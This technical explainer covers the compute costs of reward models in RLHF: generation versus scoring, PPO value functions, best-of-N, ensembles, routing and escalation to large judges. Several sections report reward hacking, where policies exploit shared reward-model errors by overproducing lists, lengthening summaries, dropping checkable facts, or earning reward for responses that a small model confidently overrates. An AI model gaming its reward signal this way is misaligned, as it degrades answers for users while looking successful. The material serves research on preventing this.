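The policy generates each token from the ones before it, so a 2,000-token response takes 2,000 sequential passes through the network. A scalar reward model processes all the tokens of the finished response in parallel, in a single pass.

In each pass, the GPU fetches the network's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. An 8-billion-parameter policy has 16 GB of weights, so 2,000 passes fetch 32,000 GB, even if all 1,024 responses fit into one batch. A 72-billion-parameter reward model that scores 32 responses at a time needs 32 passes, which fetch about 4,600 GB. Scoring takes nine times as many operations as generation but fetches a seventh as much weight data.

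Generation also becomes less efficient as responses finish. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured 1,453 tokens per second when a system was generating 24 responses at once, but only 103 when it was generating one. In a million real chatbot conversations, half of the responses had at most 378 tokens, while one in twenty had more than 1,373. A few long responses can therefore leave expensive hardware nearly idle. The paper found that generation took up more than 68.4% of RLHF training time.

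Newer runs with long reasoning spend even more of their time on generation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a median of 462 seconds per step for an 8-billion-parameter model, of which generation took 373 seconds, or 81%. This run used programs instead of a reward model to check the answers, and the checks took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the following times for one PPO step using a reward model and a 70-billion-parameter policy on 64 GPUs. It doesn't say whether the times are measurements or estimates.

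| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generation (128 responses of 512 tokens) | 30–45 |
| Reward scoring | 5–8 |
| Probabilities under the starting policy | 4–6 |
| Updating the policy | 8–12 |
| Copying the new weights | 0–3 |

Scoring takes about a tenth of the step. If the reward model is as large as the policy, scoring and generation involve the same number of operations, but generation takes about six times as long. At that ratio, scoring with the 7-billion-parameter reward model in the earlier example would take about 15% as long as generation on the same hardware, and scoring with the 72-billion one would take about 150% as long. This rough estimate suggests that the larger model would noticeably slow down training with a small policy.

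Wolf and colleagues had a similar imbalance with a gold model 17 times as large as their policy. Four rounds of RLHF took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours.

### What a thinking judge adds

Replacing the scalar reward model with a judge that writes 1,000 tokens before each verdict raises the number of operations by only half if the judge scores each response separately. It then reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per response, which brings the total to 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 44 × 10¹⁶ for one with 72 billion. The time rises much more, because the judge has to write its tokens one by one. A judge about as large as the policy would need roughly half as long as the policy took to write the responses.

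Comparing responses in pairs takes far more compute. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so the 128 prompts require 3,584 verdicts. The judge writes 3.6 million tokens, almost twice as many as the policy. With 72 billion parameters, it performs 258 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as the rest of the step. Comparing each response with one fixed reference would require only 1,024 verdicts.

### The value function in PPO

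PPO needs another large network, the value function. *ReaL* (2024) describes each PPO iteration as six calls to four networks. The policy generates responses and is then trained, the reward model and the starting policy each run one forward pass, and the value function runs a forward pass and is then trained.

According to *G-Core* (2025), the value function and the reward model usually both come from a model tuned on preference data. If the value function is initialized from the reward model, as it was for InstructGPT, the two are the same size. The reward model needs 2 operations per parameter per token, and the value function needs 8 because it is also trained.

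In the example, a 7-billion-parameter value function adds 11 × 10¹⁶ operations to the step. Removing it would save 37% of all operations and free 112 GB of memory. A 72-billion-parameter value function adds 118 × 10¹⁶ operations, and removing it would save 72% and free 1,150 GB. Developers who make several training passes over each batch, as PPO allows, would save more operations. The percentage of time saved would probably be smaller, because generation takes up so much of each step.

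GRPO needs no value function, and neither does a similar method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). In RLOO, each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

its score − average score of the other responses

For four responses with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the first response's advantage is 3 − 1/3, or 2.67. These methods need several responses per prompt, so generation takes more compute. PPO users can also save compute by starting the value function from a smaller model than the reward model.

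### Paying for every query

A policy trained with a reward model no longer needs it once training ends, but best-of-N runs the reward model on every query. Generating one 2,000-token response with the 8-billion-parameter policy takes 3.2 × 10¹³ operations. Generating 16 responses and choosing the best takes 30 times as many operations with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 160 times as many with a 72-billion-parameter one.

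The 500-step training run in the example scores 512,000 responses. Best-of-16 reaches that number after 32,000 queries, which a popular chatbot could receive within minutes.

Best-of-N sampling with a large N takes a lot of compute, even for research. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested it with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours, or 42 GPU-minutes per prompt.

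Best-of-N does have an advantage in quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the highest average reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Best-of-N therefore suits settings where queries are few and quality matters a lot. It also suits settings where the developer can't retrain the policy.

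### Several small reward models instead of one large one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If one of them overrates a bad response, the others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles of five, trained on the same data but with different random seeds. The seed determined the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores:

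- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty, λ, times the variance of the scores

Suppose four reward models give a bad response 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good response 1.8. Using the mean ranks the bad response higher, by 2 to 1.8. Using the lowest score ranks the good one higher, by 1.8 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the third method also ranks the good response higher, because the bad one's variance of 4 lowers its score from 2 to 0.

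The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not.

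PPO also needed a small KL penalty. A KL penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation when the researchers used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty. A single proxy reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times stronger, which noticeably lowered the final reward. Four or five ensemble members were enough for most of the benefit.

The researchers argued that an ensemble is cheaper than a larger reward model because it doesn't require pretraining a larger language model. This argument is weaker now that developers can download pretrained models of many sizes. But scoring with five 7-billion-parameter models still costs about half as much as scoring with one 72-billion-parameter model. The experiments don't show which is better for the same money, because five of the 44-million-parameter proxies have 220 million parameters together and the next larger single proxy had 1.3 billion. Ensembles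 still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, so developers can combine the two approaches.

### Why the members need to differ

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether fine-tuning with different random seeds makes reward models different enough. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

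At each size, the 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training distribution. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave different responses the highest score more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining made more of the same mistakes, and they scored each other's top responses higher than models with different pretraining did.

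The table shows how often summaries chosen by best-of-N with 3-billion-parameter reward models beat summaries from the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3 |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

Different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. With PPO, it also made overoptimisation rarer, but didn't always prevent it.

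Some faults remained because all the reward models in the ensemble shared them. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers came to be lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In a second task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

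The scores from an ensemble's members also need to be comparable. Each prompt's zero point is arbitrary, so one member might score every response to a prompt higher than another member does. The lowest score for that prompt would then always come from the same member. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most developers, but they can start from published models of different families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a reward of this kind, which averaged four language models' judgements of whether a maths solution was correct. One judge was the policy itself, and the others were frozen models from three other families. The averaged reward was smoother than a single judge's, but with long training it still kept rising while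 the policy's true accuracy fell, as had happened with one judge.

### How much an extra member is worth

The value of an ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for the effective number of members, the number of fully independent models that would reduce random error equally well:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

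Here J is the actual number of members and ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, however many members the developer adds.

They also proved a limit on how much best-of-N can overrate the response it selects. If the errors follow a normal distribution and average zero, the expected excess is at most

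√(2v log N)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. With one reward model whose error has a variance of 1, the limit for N = 64 is 2.9. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 lower it to 2.2, and five independent ones lower it to 1.3.

Checking where an ensemble's members disagree can reveal some errors, but not the ones they all share. If every member gives lists one extra point, their scores look the same as they would if lists were one point better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that a growing ensemble approaches the gold reward's performance if its errors average out to zero, but not if the members share errors.

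### Sharing or averaging weights

Several methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble using fewer resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes three in its review of earlier work. One gives a single network several output layers, each with its own score. Another trains a separate LoRA adapter for each ensemble member on a shared base model. The third averages the weights of several reward models into one network.

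The table compares their costs in the earlier training step, with 7-billion-parameter networks and adapters that each add 1% to the base model's weights.

| Reward model | Weights in memory (GB) | Operations for scoring (× 10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 14 | 2.9 |
| Five full copies | 70 | 14.3 |
| Five adapters on one base | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| Five output layers on one base | 14 | 2.9 |
| Average of five models' weights | 14 | 2.9 |
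| One 72-billion-parameter model | 144 | 29.5 |

Adapters save memory but not computation. Each one changes the network's internal states, so a system with five adapters has to process every response five times. Five output layers need only one pass, but they all receive the same internal state. If that state doesn't distinguish a correct proof from one that only looks correct, none of the five scores will. This may be why a comparison cited in *UMM-RM* found adapters more effective than multiple output layers against overoptimisation.

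Weight averaging has the lowest cost once the models exist, and *UMM-RM* reports that it makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar responses. But the networks must have the same architecture and, in practice, must start from the same pretrained weights, so a developer can't average a Llama model with a Gemma one. The merged model also gives no measure of how much the original models disagree. Averaging can fail even for related networks, as it did when Pan tried to merge the TinyRM specialists.

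All three methods rely on a single pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this limits what the methods can achieve, although their experiments used only full copies.

### Choosing one reward model per pair

Another approach is to keep several reward models but run only one for each pair. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) points out that the best model overall isn't the best at everything. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model came first overall, but LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model, beat it on factual questions.

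The router is a small network first trained on labelled pairs to estimate which reward model tends to be right on each kind of pair. The router keeps updating these estimates while the policy trains, and sometimes selects a reward model whose accuracy is still uncertain. Policies trained with the router did better than those trained with any single candidate or with an ensemble.

Each pair needs only one reward model and a pass through the router. But every candidate reward model has to stay in memory unless the developer uses outside services. Routing also doesn't help when all the candidates get a pair wrong.

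### Calling a large judge only for uncertain pairs

A small reward model can also handle most pairs and send the rest to a stronger judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The reward model compares two responses directly and estimates its uncertainty from how much the pair differs from its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

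The measure leaves out pairs on which people disagree, because a stronger judge can't resolve those disagreements. The researchers avoided scalar reward models because the zero point of a scalar reward is arbitrary, which makes the models' uncertainty hard to define.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and the time for the whole test.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs (%) | Accuracy, random pairs (%) | Time, uncertain pairs (s) | Time, random pairs (s) |
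|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 | 107 |
| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 245 | 208 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 540 | 361 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 | 541 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 | 1,113 |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave about the same accuracy as sending a random 42.5%, in less than half the time. But uncertain pairs take the judge longer, so sending the most uncertain 24.1% took almost half as long as sending every pair.

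The method closed less of the gap on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style is misleading. The small model alone got 44.9% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 78.9%, but sending 44.1% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the hard pairs to only 65.3%. Many of the remaining mistakes must have been on pairs that resembled the reward model's training data.

When Xu and colleagues used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the gains were small. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.5% to 28.1% with the reward model alone, and to 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged 18.3% of the pairs. When DeepSeek-R1 instead judged a similar number of pairs chosen at random, the win rate was 28.5%.

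### When confidence is a poor guide

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with newer models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Their first judge was JEV, a commercial model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict and no text. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgements and typically takes 0.15 seconds for each, while GPT-6 costs $12.18 per 1,000 and takes 1.89 seconds. At that price, using GPT-6 to judge all 3,584 pairs in the earlier training step would cost about $44, or $22,000 over 500 steps.

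JEV judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 judged the pairs where JEV's average confidence was below 90%, which made up 31.5% of the 1,610 held-out pairs. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It can beat GPT-6, the stronger judge, because the two make different mistakes.

The savings were smaller on harder questions. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, the combination sent 65% of pairs to GPT-6. In a later test on two new sets of pairs with checkable answers, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and cut the cost by only a quarter.

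The researchers also replaced JEV with Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. It decided a pair if its two scores differed by at least 4, and GPT-6 decided the rest. The combination beat GPT-6 alone by 2.8 points on RewardBench at 22% of the cost, but fell 6.7 points behind it on JudgeBench. The reward model decided only a third of the JudgeBench pairs, so it must have trailed GPT-6 by about 20 points on those. A large gap between two scores is therefore not reliable evidence that a scalar reward model is right about a difficult question.

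Picking from many responses also makes confidence less reliable. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stricter confidence thresholds led to better agreement with people. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge chose among five summaries, a stricter threshold gave worse agreement in 14% of comparisons between thresholds. With 20 summaries, this rose to 34%, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. When the judge first made a shortlist and then chose from it, the figure fell to 4% or less at each stage. A developer combining best-of-N with a large judge could use the small reward model to make the shortlist.

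*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that combinations of judges could match the best single judge for less than half its cost on seven datasets, and for as little as 5.6%. But the cheap judges were "wrong in the same places" as the expensive ones, and errors that both make are the hardest to catch. On one dataset of essays, the best combination sent 98.5% of pairs to the stronger judge, so it saved almost nothing.

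Only one of these experiments with a second judge, the one by Xu and colleagues, involved training a policy. Training could make confident mistakes more common, because a policy earns the highest rewards from responses that the small model confidently overrates, and those responses are never sent to the large judge. Also sending the large judge a random sample of confident verdicts would show whether this is happening, but would require some extra calls.
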